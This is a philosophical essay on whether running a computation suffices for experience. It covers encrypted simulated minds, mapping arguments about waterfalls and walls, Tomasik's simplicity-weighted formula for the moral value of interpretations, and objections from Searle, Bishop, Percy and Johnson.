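Scientists also face a milder version of the problem with unencrypted systems. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a neural network that learned to classify inputs by an easy feature and a hard one, both with perfect accuracy on new examples. The easy feature explained over half of the variation in the layer just before the output, and the hard one only about 5%. A researcher looking for the most prominent patterns could easily miss half of what the network was doing. The paper presents homomorphic encryption as an extreme case, in which the visible patterns have almost no relation to the computation.

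### Losing the key

An argument for the consciousness of encrypted minds appeared in 2025. It starts from the assumption that an ordinary computer simulation can be conscious, and jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, builds on it in three steps:

1. Encrypt the simulation and keep the key beside the machine. Encryption is now just another layer of software, and we can recover everything the mind did.
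2. Move the key away a centimetre at a time, until it is a light-year away. It is hard to believe that the mind disappears at some particular centimetre.
3. Destroy the key. A mind here can't depend on an event a light-year away that makes no difference to anything nearby.

To support the first step, the post describes a company that encrypts its simulated workers so that they can do their jobs, which might even include writing papers about consciousness, without experiencing the work. It would be strange if encryption alone let the company get all this work without creating any experience. This seems right if one accepts the starting assumption, because the encrypted program, unlike a lookup table of finished answers, still goes through the original calculation step by step.

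If the encryption is secure, which nobody has proved, someone with a complete physical description of the machine could not work out the mind's beliefs in any reasonable time. Yet the mind has access to its own beliefs. According to jessicata, either minds go beyond reality itself, or reality has more computing power or more information than physics describes.

One commenter replied that the appearance of a rainbow may also be too hard to calculate from a description of every particle in the air, and nobody infers that rainbows go beyond physics. The physical facts could determine the appearance even if there is no efficient way to calculate it. This is a good reply, and it also applies to pain. Even if we can't detect a pain, the physical facts may still determine whether it exists.

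Another commenter said that brains are effectively already encrypted, because we don't know how they work. But as someone else noted, we can observe a brain's inputs and outputs, and notice when it returns to a similar state. With the encrypted machine, all of this would look random.

The exchange is mostly about knowledge and belief, but it has uncomfortable ethical implications. If the three steps are sound, destroying the key doesn't relieve the pain; it only prevents anyone from finding out about it. *Secure homes for digital people* proposes using encryption, together with a stronger and much slower technique, to protect simulated people from whoever owns the hardware, but this would also hide any suffering among them. A commenter on the 2025 post pointed out that some schemes let anyone with a public key encrypt new data and combine them with the hidden computation. In principle, a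 rescuer could add an encrypted program that looked for suffering and stopped it, without the rescuer ever learning what it had found.

The main views give different verdicts on the encrypted person:

| View | Is the encrypted person in pain? | Does the waterfall contain the same pain? |
|---|---|---|
| Any mapping is enough (Moravec) | Yes | Yes |
| The system needs the right causes and counterfactuals (Chalmers) | Probably | No |
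| The interpretation must not do the computing | Yes, if it is enough that a short key could exist | No |
| Only something with the causal powers of a brain is conscious (Searle) | No | No |

The answer in the second row is "probably" because many schemes encrypt each bit separately. If we replaced an encrypted 0 in the machine's memory with an encrypted 1, the later steps would change as the original program requires. It is less clear what Ma and Kanai should say, because they require groups of states to make a real difference to the system, and these differences are practically invisible without the key.

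For the condition in the third row, it is more reasonable to require that a short and easy translation exists than that somebody can use it. Under the second requirement, the person would stop being in pain when the last copy of the key was destroyed, and start again if someone guessed the key.

In his talk, Aaronson also explores, without endorsing it, the view that a conscious system must continually turn microscopic fluctuations into lasting records, in a way that no outsider could copy or simulate accurately. A simulation on a digital computer would fail this condition whether or not it was encrypted.

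### Why a key doesn't fit every waterfall

If a mind can look like noise, perhaps the noise of a waterfall is an encrypted mind whose key we haven't found. A reader of the 2025 post asked whether every string of bits would then encode every possible mind. In the same discussion, jessicata noted that almost all short keys would turn a given string into more noise.

We can check this by counting. Suppose each state of a simulated mind takes a million bits, and we record 100 successive states of some water, with a million bits for each. There are 2^100,000,000 possible records. A program without inputs always does the same thing from the same starting state, so at most 2^1,000,000 of the possible sequences follow its rules. A key of 1,000 bits allows 2^1,000 ways of decrypting the record. If the record is random and each key turns different records into different sequences, the chance that any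 key reveals a correct run is at most

2^1,000 × 2^1,000,000 ÷ 2^100,000,000 = 2^−98,999,000.

Even if we also tried every program up to ten million bits long, the chance would be only about 1 in 2^89,000,000, and it would shrink with every additional step we recorded.

A longer key changes this. Suppose the water's record is 0110 and we want to read it as 1010. We can use the key 1100, where each 1 means "flip this bit". A key of this kind can turn any record into any run of the same length. But it must be as long as the run, and we can't write it down without already knowing the run. The key would contain the whole mind, as in Putnam's mapping. Designing a special decryption method for the waterfall wouldn't help, because the method would have to contain the missing information.

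Keys of intermediate length are more puzzling. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) argues from a simplified form of homomorphic encryption that no algorithm could generate experiences just like those of a particular human. Stoica's encrypted server, whose data would become different minds under different keys, raises a similar problem. Both differ from the ordinary case, in which one short key reveals a mind and the others reveal noise. In 2025, a commenter imagined a computation that decrypts to one mind under one key and to a different, barely conscious mind under another, but jessicata did not know whether anyone could deliberately encrypt two minds this way.

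## Weighting interpretations by simplicity

A short key can reveal an encrypted mind, but a key as long as the mind's whole history has to contain the mind itself. Keys can also be any length in between. For Almond, a mind exists however long the key needed to reveal it, but it counts for less as the key gets longer. This is consistent with premise 2, on which any mapping is enough for implementation, but it gives very little weight to minds that only contrived mappings reveal.

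### A mind that encrypts itself

Almond defended this idea in the discussion under steven0461's post. He imagines a mind that lives in a virtual world on a computer and gradually encrypts itself. Each step makes the mind slightly harder to detect, and the steps never end. Anyone who thinks a well-hidden mind doesn't exist has to say at which step this one disappears.

SilasBarta suggested that a mind isn't there if the program that finds it is longer than the mind's own program. Almond replied that it would be strange if a mind whose program is 10²¹ bits long were conscious when a program of 10²¹ bits could find it, but not when the finding program needed one more bit. SilasBarta asked who would buy a computer if they had to check every answer themselves. Almond agreed that he would want his money back, but said he would also want it back if the finding program were one bit shorter than the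 computer's own.

He therefore gives each mind a "measure". Many programs could search a physical system for a mind, and a mind's measure is the share of them that find it. There are infinitely many such programs, so we need a rule for picking them to define the share. If we choose each bit by tossing a coin, we get a particular 10-bit program about once in 1,024 attempts and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. A mind that a short program can find has a large measure, and each step of encryption reduces that measure a little.

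Moravec (1999) proposes a similar idea in *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*. He accepts every interpretation that contains a self-aware observer, but expects us to find ourselves in the universes that need the least initial information to explain us.

Almond's argument is better than Moravec's earlier one about decodings because it doesn't treat the two ends of the scale alike. But something that shrinks gradually can still reach zero, as a drying puddle does. The example also starts with a real computer that keeps running the mind's program however well the encryption hides it. No amount of added encryption turns that computer into a waterfall, where nothing ever ran the program. So we can accept that the hidden mind never disappears and still give the waterfall's mind zero measure.

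### Tomasik's weighted sum

Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, turns a similar idea into a formula for the moral value of a physical system p:

value of p = Σ V(c(p, i)) × w(p, i, c(p, i)), summed over all interpretations i.

Here c(p, i) is the computation that the system performs under interpretation i, V is the moral value of that computation, and w is the weight of the interpretation. The weights for each system add up to 1, so the formula gives a weighted average of V over all the system's interpretations.

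Tomasik suggests making the weight w proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the interpretation. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that takes a full description of the physical system and prints the matching description of the computation at every step. For an ordinary computer, the program might apply one rule everywhere, such as "below half a volt means 0 and anything else means 1". If we chose a separate rule for each of a billion memory cells, the program would need about a billion extra bits to list our choices, so the weight would fall by a factor of about 2^1,000,000,000.

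Suppose a system has only two interpretations. Under the first, which takes 10 bits, it is in mild pain with a value of −1. Under the second, which takes 20 bits, it is burning alive for a minute, with Tomasik's value of −400. The second interpretation has 1/1,024 the weight of the first, so the weights are about 0.999 and 0.001 when scaled to add up to 1. The system's value is about −0.999 − 0.390 = −1.39. If the second interpretation took 30 bits, it would contribute only about −0.0004, even though the burning would be just as bad.

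Simplicity can also help tell pleasure from pain. In another of Tomasik's examples, a machine repeats an action after receiving the signals 0011, 0110 and 0111, and avoids it after receiving 1111, 1011 and 1000. The simplest interpretation is that signals starting with 0 are rewards and those starting with 1 are punishments. We could call all six signals rewards, but then we would need a more complicated account of what the machine is doing.

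The weights can also depend on other criteria, so Chalmers's conditions become reasons to give an interpretation more or less weight. Tomasik considers a program with two branches. If there is wind in London, Santa Claus must come to New York, and if there isn't, the Earth must go round the sun. On a calm day, the world does what the program requires. But interpreting the world as running this program gets a low weight, because Santa Claus wouldn't have come if the wind had blown. Tomasik doesn't insist on a weight of zero, since he shares Bishop's doubts about whether unused branches can affect experience.

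In *Triviality arguments against functionalism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith examines the arguments of Hinckfuss, Putnam and Searle. Tomasik quotes him as also favouring "a gradient distinction between more and less natural realizations". Godfrey-Smith applies this distinction only to systems that already have the right inputs and outputs, which would exclude the waterfall before any weighting. According to Tomasik, Godfrey-Smith also warns that some criteria for naturalness could bring back the physical requirements that functionalists wanted to avoid.

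### Two calculations

The weights affect complicated minds very differently from simple ones. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured how long these mappings are.

Suppose we want to find a human-like mind in a waterfall. The water supplies none of the mind's history, so the mapping has to store it, and we assume this takes 10¹⁵ bits. The mapping's weight is then about 2^−(10¹⁵). Even if there were 10¹²⁰ systems like the waterfall, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, they would make little difference. Since 10¹²⁰ is about 2³⁹⁹, their total weight would be about

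2³⁹⁹ × 2^−(10¹⁵) = 2^−(10¹⁵ − 399).

Subtracting 399 from a million billion changes almost nothing, so the human-like minds practically vanish.

Suppose a 100-bit mapping is enough to find a very simple process that resembles pain, such as a system moving away from something. Its weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 8 × 10⁻³¹. If we can apply the mapping to each of 10⁸⁰ particles, the total weight is about 8 × 10⁴⁹. That total could outweigh the welfare of all human beings combined, unless such a process has almost no value.

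Tomasik recognises that his formula favours simple computations. He gives the example of an automaton that moves from one state to another whatever its input. If we call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second, any physical process reliably implements the automaton. The formula also favours short runs, because a mapping for three steps needs less information than a mapping for a million.

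He compares the minds that drop out of the sum to Boltzmann brains, brains that form when randomly moving particles happen to come together in the right way. He pictures a mapping as a set of arrows from physical states to computational ones, and imagines the arrows moving at random until they happen to pick out a brain. He guesses that a contrived mapping of his brain onto a wall should have a weight similar to the probability that random particles will form a Boltzmann brain in a given period. He says he hasn't worked this out rigorously.

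Both numbers are tiny because many details have to come out right by chance. But a Boltzmann brain is a rare physical object, and if one did form, its parts would briefly affect one another as a brain's parts do. The wall already exists, and changing how we interpret it doesn't change the wall itself. A low probability means that we will rarely find a Boltzmann brain, but it doesn't explain why a mind already in the wall should matter less.

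### Suffering in simple physics

Tomasik discusses two ways to respond to the dominance of simple processes. We could give them such a low value V that their large weight doesn't matter, or we could accept that they dominate. He was sceptical of the second option at first but came to find it plausible.

Reducing Suffering's *Is there suffering in fundamental physics* compares roughly 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms in the observable universe with 10¹⁰ human beings. If each atom has more than 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's sentience, the atoms have more sentience in total. This comparison may understate the total for physics if smaller or briefer events also count. Tomasik adds that intelligent life can last at most about 10²⁰⁰ years on a generous estimate, while tiny fluctuations in empty space might continue almost forever. But he also mentions a 2014 proposal by the physicist Sean Carroll and colleagues that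 these fluctuations stop once space becomes quiet enough.

To explain why someone might think an atom has some sentience, Tomasik compares a hand that pulls back from a hot stove with two protons that repel each other. We can describe both abstractly as "if a certain condition holds, move away." The hand's reflex involves vastly more processing, but he sees this as a difference of degree, with no point at which a process becomes too simple to matter. He therefore feels a very small amount of concern for basic physics, though he would still give animals part of his attention even if physics outweighed them in total.

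Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, argues more generally that every physical process has at least a trace of what we call consciousness. He compares consciousness with life, whose boundary is hard to draw. Viruses have genes and evolve, but they have no cells or metabolism of their own. Even a rock has some lifelike properties, since it absorbs energy and can split into smaller rocks. But the rock example might only show that we can stretch the word "life" until it fits anything, and there can still be clear cases on either side of a blurred boundary.

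Augustine Lee objected that a car can drive, but its steering wheel doesn't drive even a little. Tomasik accepts that consciousness might likewise depend on complicated structures, but he thinks the relevant operations are more varied and more basic than those involved in driving. This seems to be the main disagreement about simple physics. Under Premise 1, the right computation is enough for experience, but a functionalist can add that switching between two states is never the right computation. Such switching would then have exactly zero value, however many particles were involved.

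Without that addition, the formula gives human beings even less relative weight than the comparison of 8 × 10⁴⁹ with 10¹⁰ suggests, because brains need interpretation too. A program that finds someone's mind in a list of their particles has to define neurons and signals. Suppose this program is only 1,000 bits long, which is probably far too short. Each person's interpretation then has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and ten billion people have a total weight of about 10⁻²⁹¹. For people to outweigh the simple processes in the second calculation, each person's experience would have to be about 10³⁴¹ times as valuable as that of each process.

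We could choose values that differ this much without making the minds in waterfalls matter again. If the same mind occurs in a brain and in a waterfall, V is the same for both and only the weights differ. On the assumptions above, the brain's interpretation gets 2^(10¹⁵ − 1,000) times the weight of the waterfall's, whatever value we give the mind. But the comparison between people and particles depends on how we value very different computations, and the weighting doesn't help us choose those values.

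If simple processes do dominate, we also need to know whether their total value is positive or negative. The repulsion between two electrons seems like avoidance, while the attraction between an electron and a proton seems like seeking. But Tomasik isn't sure this difference matters morally, since any force on a particle might suggest that it is dissatisfied where it is. He thinks it about equally likely that most people, after careful thought, would find net happiness or net suffering in physics. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, agrees that we can't rule out suffering in the simplest physical processes, but that doesn't tell us how much there is.

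### The choice of language

We can make any mapping short to describe by choosing a suitable language. Suppose a programming language has a one-symbol command that prints a complete history of Napoleon's mind. In this language, a mapping from a waterfall to Napoleon's mind takes almost no bits to describe.

The usual response is the invariance theorem, a basic result about Kolmogorov complexity. If A and B are universal languages, meaning that each can express every possible program, then there is a number d such that

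|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ d for every x.

K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program in language A that outputs x, and K_B(x) is the length of the shortest such program in language B. The theorem is true because we can run any program from one language in the other by putting a translator in front of it. The translator adds the same number of bits whatever the program is.

If two languages differ by 200 bits, the length of about 25 typed characters, the results of the two calculations could change as follows:

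| Calculation | Total weight in the first language | Total weight if the mapping takes 200 bits more |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like minds in 10¹²⁰ waterfalls | 2^−(10¹⁵ − 399) | 2^−(10¹⁵ − 199) |
| Pain-like processes in 10⁸⁰ particles | 8 × 10⁴⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The change makes no practical difference to the waterfalls, but it reduces the particles from an overwhelming majority to almost nothing. The theorem therefore supports the result about waterfalls but gives little support to the one about particles. Even its support for the waterfall result is incomplete, since the translator for the Napoleon language would have to contain Napoleon's history. We need a reason to rule out such languages.

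To find such a reason, Almond proposed comparing two languages directly, without relying on a third language, a machine or the laws of physics, to see which was less biased towards particular uses. A commenter under steven0461's post objected that Almond wanted things that are complicated in reality to have long descriptions, which is another bias. That bias may be sensible, but to apply it we would already need to know which things are complicated in reality, which K was supposed to measure.

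### Whether the long mappings add up

Contrived mappings have tiny weights, but there are many of them. There are 2ᴷ strings of K bits. If each string were a program with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1. The sum over all lengths would then be infinite, so we couldn't rescale the weights to add up to 1.

Mathematicians avoid this by using languages in which no complete program is the beginning of another, just as no complete telephone number is the beginning of another. The programs might be 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. According to Kraft's inequality, the weights in any such language add up to at most 1.

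We also need a steep formula to keep the total weight of all possible programs finite. The number of programs roughly doubles with every extra bit, so their weights have to fall at about the same rate. If we used weights of 1/K² instead, a mapping of 10¹⁵ bits would have a weight of 10⁻³⁰, and 10¹²⁰ waterfalls would have a total weight of 10⁹⁰, so the human-like minds would matter again.

The calculation for the waterfall considered only one of many human-like histories. Perhaps a billion of the 10¹⁵ bits are enough to make a history human-like, and the rest only determine which human-like history it is. There would then be 2^(10¹⁵ − 10⁹) such histories, with a total weight of about 2^−(10⁹). This is far greater than the weight of one history, but still so small that the total across 10¹²⁰ waterfalls would be negligible.

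A short program might be a bigger problem for this weighting. K depends on a program's length but not on how long it takes to run, and Tomasik's definition doesn't require the program to use the description of the water it receives. The program could start from the simple laws of some universe, simulate billions of years, and print the history of a mind that evolves there. If this took only 300 bits, including directions for finding the mind, then 10¹²⁰ systems would have a total weight of about 5 × 10²⁹. Nobody knows how short such a program could be, but Moravec's view that simple universes best explain our existence gives us some reason to expect it to be much shorter than 10¹⁵ bits.

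A mind found this way does not depend on the water, since applying the same program to a teaspoon would produce the same mind. Almond accepts the consequence that an interpretation can produce a mind from no data at all. For anyone who doesn't, the obvious change is to credit the system only with the bits it saves us. SilasBarta suggested something similar: a physical process partly implements an algorithm if we can learn something about the algorithm's results by learning about the process. We learn nothing about the mind from the water, so the water would get no credit.

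We could instead limit how long the program may run. But this would greatly reduce the weight of the encrypted person from the previous section, whose machine performs the original calculations in hidden form. Without a limit, a short program might find her by trying every key until one worked, even if the search took longer than the age of the universe. If the limit ruled out that search, the program would have to contain the key, and a key of 1,000 bits would divide her weight by about 10³⁰¹. A company could then make the suffering of its simulated workers count for almost nothing by encrypting them, which is hard to accept if they are still suffering.

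### What a smaller measure means

In Almond's view, measure is statistical, and a mind with little of it is like a smaller number of observers. He doesn't claim that a hidden mind feels less, and such a mind wouldn't notice if its measure fell.

Almond supports this with a case in which two simulations of you are about to open a box. One will see a red ball and the other a blue ball, and you don't know which you are. We then make the second simulation slightly harder to find and ask how strongly you now expect to see blue. Someone who thinks that a hidden mind is only partly real has to decide when to stop considering that they might be that mind. He thinks it is more reasonable to become gradually less confident of seeing blue, which is how measure works.

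Another commenter, loqi, was not convinced by Almond's claim that there were more ways to find some minds than others, and asked "More ways for who to find you?" A mind might encrypt itself and give the key to a few friends. They could find it easily and everybody else would struggle to, but it is hard to believe that it exists more for its friends. Loqi also questioned whether there was anything to be uncertain about in the case of the balls, since both simulations continue from the same person and both outcomes happen.

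Even if Almond is right about what you should expect to see, it doesn't follow that a pain matters in proportion to its measure. Bostrom allowed fractions of an experience when a machine's parts were unreliable, which is a physical difference in the machine. But two equally reliable machines could run the same mind through the same calculations, and the two runs could still differ greatly in measure because only one was encrypted. Treating measure like a head count extends duplication, the view that two runs contain twice the experience, to cases where there is only one run. That extension needs its own argument, since Almond says there are no absolute numbers of minds here.

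### Facts or moral choices

Tomasik thinks that only physics is real at the basic level, and that we attribute consciousness to physical systems. He proposes that we call a process conscious to the degree that we feel moral concern for it. On this definition, the weights aren't discoveries about how much experience there is. We can use the weighted sum to make our concerns more consistent, but we can't use it to decide whom to be concerned about without relying on those same concerns.

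Tomasik defends this by pointing out that any large enough block of wood contains the shape of a table that we could carve out. This doesn't make shape irrelevant to being a table. We call something a table when it is natural to do so, and he thinks we should treat minds the same way. Critics will answer that being in pain seems to make a difference to a person, while being called a table makes no difference to a block of wood. Tomasik replies that this intuition relies on an extra property of consciousness, beyond the physics, which he says doesn't exist.

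Some differences between mappings don't depend on anyone's moral attitudes. A model of a thirsty dog's brain helps us predict that the dog will go to its water bowl, while a contrived mapping between a wall and the same dog's brain doesn't help us predict anything about the wall. As with Putnam's mapping, though, this doesn't settle whether the difference matters for pain.

Tomasik tried to base the weights on probability instead. Imagine that a physical history p came from some unknown computation c under an interpretation i. By Bayes' theorem, which tells us how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence,

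P(c, i | p) ∝ P(p | c, i) × P(c, i).

The last term, the prior probability, favours simple computations and interpretations. The other term on the right favours computations detailed enough to predict exactly what the system did. Scientists also judge physical theories by combining simplicity with predictive success. Tomasik realised that as the system runs for longer, the highest weight may therefore go to the laws of physics, with every particle representing itself. The two terms would then not pick out a computation between a two-state switch and a complete description of every particle.

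This would be an objective answer to what a waterfall computes, and we would find no hidden minds there. But we would find none in a brain either, since a brain also follows the laws of physics. To recognize minds in people, we have to prefer a less detailed description in which neurons and signals matter more than individual particles. If that preference is a moral choice, someone who feels no concern for protons can assign zero value to the repulsion between them without making a mistake, and would no longer have any obligation based on the 8 × 10⁴⁹ figure.

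## Denying that computation is enough for experience

Most of the replies so far keep premise 1, the claim that the right computation is enough for experience, and change what counts as a computation or how much it counts. Other critics accept the mappings and conclude that running a program isn't what makes anything feel. They oppose a popular family of views. *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* (Percy 2024) cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which functionalism was the most popular account of consciousness.

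### Who assigns the symbols

Searle first attacked the idea of thinking computers in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook that matches symbols with symbols. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that syntax, the manipulation of symbols by rules, isn't enough for understanding.

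This argument grants that a computer really follows syntactic rules, a concession Searle later withdrew. As Ma and Kanai summarise his later view, syntax isn't intrinsic to physics, since the same physical states can be interpreted in incompatible ways. A molecule in a wall has mass whether or not anyone is looking, but it stands for a 0 only if someone interprets it that way.

Searle allowed that a stricter definition of computation might prevent his wall from running WordStar, but he thought this wouldn't help, because the stricter definition would still be about symbols. Chalmers, for example, requires a system's states to cause one another in the right way, which rules out the wall but not an ordinary computer. Someone still has to decide which of the computer's voltages count as 0s and which as 1s, because their physical properties don't determine this. If the same is true of brains,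 a brain runs a program only under somebody's interpretation, and a toothache can't consist in how somebody interprets the patient's brain.

Bishop notes that reading 5 volts as "true" is only one engineering convention. In the RS232 standard, −15 to −3 volts means "true" and +3 to +15 volts means "false". He also describes a gate that puts out 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts does. He concedes that a more complex system allows fewer consistent readings, but thinks that what it computes will always depend partly on the observer's choice.

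*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion, that computation can't produce experience because it presupposes it. Physical processes are continuous, while a computation has a finite set of distinct states. Lerchner argues that only an agent that already has experiences can divide a continuous process into such states, which he compares to making a map. He doesn't claim that only living things can be conscious, but he says that if a machine ever were, the reason would be its physical constitution and not its program. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but the views are his own, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

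Ma and Kanai reply that a transistor doesn't switch because someone calls a voltage "1". This seems right, and it weakens Bishop's example of the gate. AND and OR are the same pattern with the names "true" and "false" swapped, and we saw that renaming an automaton's states doesn't change the computation. If experience depends on the pattern, a functionalist can let observers choose the names.

The choice of groups is a harder problem. Shagrir's gate computes AND or OR depending on which voltages we count as the same, and Lerchner's argument is also about dividing things into groups. But on Piccinini's mechanistic account, how the circuit responds to voltages determines which ones belong together, so no experiencing agent is needed to group them. Ma and Kanai therefore think Lerchner needs a further premise to conclude from the arbitrariness of labels that all computation depends on an interpreter.

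### Dancing with pixies

Bishop's main argument against premise 1 has the name "Dancing with Pixies", after a paper he published in 2002. It is a reductio ad absurdum:

1. Suppose that running a suitable program is enough to give a computer experiences.
2. Then experiences are everywhere, because every open physical system passes through the same series of states as that program does on a given input.
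3. Given what science tells us about the physical world, it is implausible that experiences are everywhere.
4. So running a program is not enough to give a computer experiences.

The pixies are the minds that would otherwise be dancing in every cup of tea.

If the argument works, running a program is never enough to make a computer feel pain. A computer might still feel pain because of what it is made of, so Bishop's title *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain* overstates what he proves. The argument also applies to people. Bishop thinks it undermines every computational explanation of the mind, so the brain's computations wouldn't explain why a toothache hurts.

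Most critics attack step 2 for relying on Putnam's kind of mapping. Peter Fletcher of Keele University objected that a machine recognises a string of letters only if it can also deal correctly with other strings. Bishop answers that recognising strings is an ability, which by definition covers many cases, and that having an experience isn't an ability of this kind.

In 2006, Chrisley also objected to Bishop's argument about deleting a robot's unused branches. The deletions also remove the tests the robot uses to choose a branch, and the robot was actually carrying out those tests. Bishop replies that compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, often remove a test whose result can't vary, such as whether 11 is greater than 10. If the tests mattered, a robot's pain could depend on which compiler its makers had used. This is a bigger problem for the view that the written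 program determines the experience than for the view that the machine's activity does, because code from different compilers makes the machine do slightly different things.

Step 3 won't persuade panpsychists, who believe that experience is present throughout the physical world. Percy doubts that our resistance to panpsychism is good evidence against it. He suggests that this resistance comes from our ability to see things from another's point of view, which children develop between the ages of about one and three. This ability probably evolved for dealing with animals and other people, so it may be a poor guide to whether rivers have experiences.

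But Bishop's conclusion is much stranger than ordinary panpsychism. A panpsychist might say that a cup of tea has a faint trace of experience, whereas step 2 gives the tea every experience that any program could have. Stoica argues that if all those minds existed, we should expect our own view of the world to be far less coherent than it is. This gives us a reason to reject the conclusion without relying on our instincts about tea. Step 3 is therefore fairly secure as a denial of this extreme claim, and the argument depends mostly on step 2. Anyone who thinks that a system's active parts must cause one another's changes can reject step 2 and keep premise 1.

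### Three choices behind every algorithm

Percy accepts that causal and counterfactual conditions have removed most of the threat from examples like walls and cups of tea, and he doesn't rely on them. But he argues that even when a physical system has exactly the right causal structure, we have to make three choices before we can say which algorithm it is running.

We have to decide where the system ends. Percy imagines a laptop that displays a maths question, and a robot that reads the screen, works out the answer and says it aloud. For a blind user, the relevant algorithm runs through both the laptop and the robot, but for someone watching the screen, it may end at the laptop. The two machines are causally connected, and physics doesn't determine where to divide them.

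We also have to decide which inputs and outputs to use. Suppose that a device behaves as follows:

| The two inputs | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Both are 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 0 and the other is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we look only at the first output, the device shows whether the inputs differ. If we look only at the second, it is an AND gate. If we look at both, it adds two one-digit binary numbers, and the second output is the digit we carry. Similarly, a grandfather clock divides half a day into 12 equal parts if we watch the hour hand reach each number, and into 11 if we watch for the hands to overlap.

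Finally, we have to decide what the outputs mean. The outputs 1, 0, 0 are a hundred if we read them as decimal and four if we read them as binary. Percy thinks that many computational theories can allow for this choice, because the causal structure is the same on either reading. He thinks it is a more serious problem for theories that require a conscious state to be about something.

According to Percy, computational theories of consciousness appeal to people for three reasons: the computation affects what happens, any suitable material can carry it out, and only some things are conscious. He argues that a theorist facing the three choices must weaken at least one of these claims, and he calls this a trilemma.

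One argument for denying that computation is enough for experience is the problem of boundaries. If the brain of a woman standing in a river performs the computation for a toothache, the larger system made up of the woman and the river contains the same computation. If we count every system that contains it, each person is part of many conscious systems, and the theory no longer picks out only some things as conscious. If we require a physical boundary, such as one that quantum entanglement might supply, then what the system is made of matters too. Integrated information theory instead says that only the most conscious of the overlapping systems is conscious. Percy objects that being the most conscious adds nothing to what the system's parts were already doing, so consciousness would make no difference.

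A user can make the three choices for a laptop, but Percy argues that an observer can't make them for a mind, because the observer's point of view is itself an experience and would need another observer to explain it, and so on without end. Letting an observer make the choices would also mean that I could change whether you are conscious by looking at you differently.

Percy still keeps premise 1. He points out that a huge number of arrangements doesn't guarantee a huge number of causal mechanisms. A billion smooth grains of sand can form an astronomical number of patterns, but each grain falls to the surface once and stops, so the grains can't form a chain of logic gates. A pail of water has about 10²⁷ atoms and may still lack the mechanism for a mind. Percy wants theorists to specify which algorithm they mean, then look for it in ponds and rivers. He concludes that computationalists should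 accept that there are many more minds than they had expected.

The additional minds in his boundary problem also differ from those in the waterfall argument. The woman and the river together contain only the woman's own pain. The larger system adds to the total pain only if we count it as a second sufferer, as in Pruss's puzzle about copies.

### A bag of popcorn

Johnson (2017), in *Against Functionalism*, starts from ethics. He criticises the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group that studied how to reduce suffering and whose researchers included Tomasik. In the example that Manheim and his critics argued about, Johnson asks us to imagine shaking a bag of popcorn. Under some contrived interpretation, we have simulated somebody being tortured, but under other interpretations we haven't. Johnson says that a believer in computational theories can't tell us whether we tortured anyone,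 because there is no principled way to determine which computation a physical system performs.

Johnson thinks that we can care about something only to the extent that we can define it objectively. Suppose a group campaigned against "gnireffus" ("suffering" spelled backwards), calling it the most terrible thing in the cosmos but saying that there is no objective way to tell which physical systems have it. Johnson believes that functionalists who campaign against suffering are in a similar position. When they disagree, they can only compare intuitions. For example, Tomasik believes that animals suffer a great deal, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also holds a computational view, is confident that animals aren't conscious. Tomasik hopes that empathy and brain science will gradually bring such views together. Johnson replies that opinions can converge on the truth only if the question has a true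 answer.

The popcorn problem and the dispute about dogs are separate. Yudkowsky excludes animals because he thinks they lack higher-order reasoning. He and Tomasik disagree about which computations amount to suffering, and they could agree completely about what a dog's brain computes. Chalmers's conditions would solve the popcorn problem but would not settle the dispute about dogs. The popcorn is a problem mainly for people who, like Tomasik, deny that there is an objective fact about what a system computes.

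Johnson also says that without such a fact it is provably impossible to work out which computations matter most. This doesn't follow, because Tomasik's formula assigns a value to each computation separately from the question of which systems perform it. He needs the weights only to apply those values to a particular bag of popcorn. Johnson accepts that some interpretations are more natural than others, and encourages Tomasik's group to make this idea systematic.

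Johnson proposes that a mathematical object exactly represents each experience, and that the more symmetrical the object is, the more pleasant the experience. If this were true, we could find out whether popcorn suffers without knowing what it computes. Johnson says nobody yet knows whether the proposal is right. It would also need a rule for deriving the mathematical object from the physics of a system, and that rule would have to determine where one experiencer ends and the next begins, which was one of Percy's problems.

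### Tables and pains

Tomasik and Blackmon reply that contrived readings are a problem for every high-level concept, not just computation, as with Tomasik's table in the block of wood. Max Daniel, who directed the institute that Johnson criticised, made the same point to Johnson. He asked why we can't talk sensibly about suffering when we can do so about tables, even though the concept of a table is vague. Johnson answered that a word loses its meaning when we take it too far from its ordinary uses, and that the institute wanted to apply "suffering" to simulated brains and even video game characters.

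The analogy does show that a concept can have silly instances as well as good ones. We can't put a plate on the table inside an uncut block of wood, but that doesn't make us doubt that the kitchen table is a table. Similarly, a contrived interpretation of popcorn as performing a computation is no reason to think that brains and laptops compute nothing. This is a good answer to anyone who argues directly from Searle's wall to the conclusion that computation is never real.

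The table analogy is less helpful as a defence of premise 1. If hikers eat lunch on a flat rock, the rock may be a table to them but not to a furniture dealer, and nobody is mistaken. But if there is a definite fact about whether someone is in pain, it can't depend on what other people find it natural to say. If the right computation guarantees pain, there must also be a definite fact about whether a system performs that computation. A functionalist who believes in definite facts about experience therefore needs an objective account of implementation, which the analogy doesn't provide.

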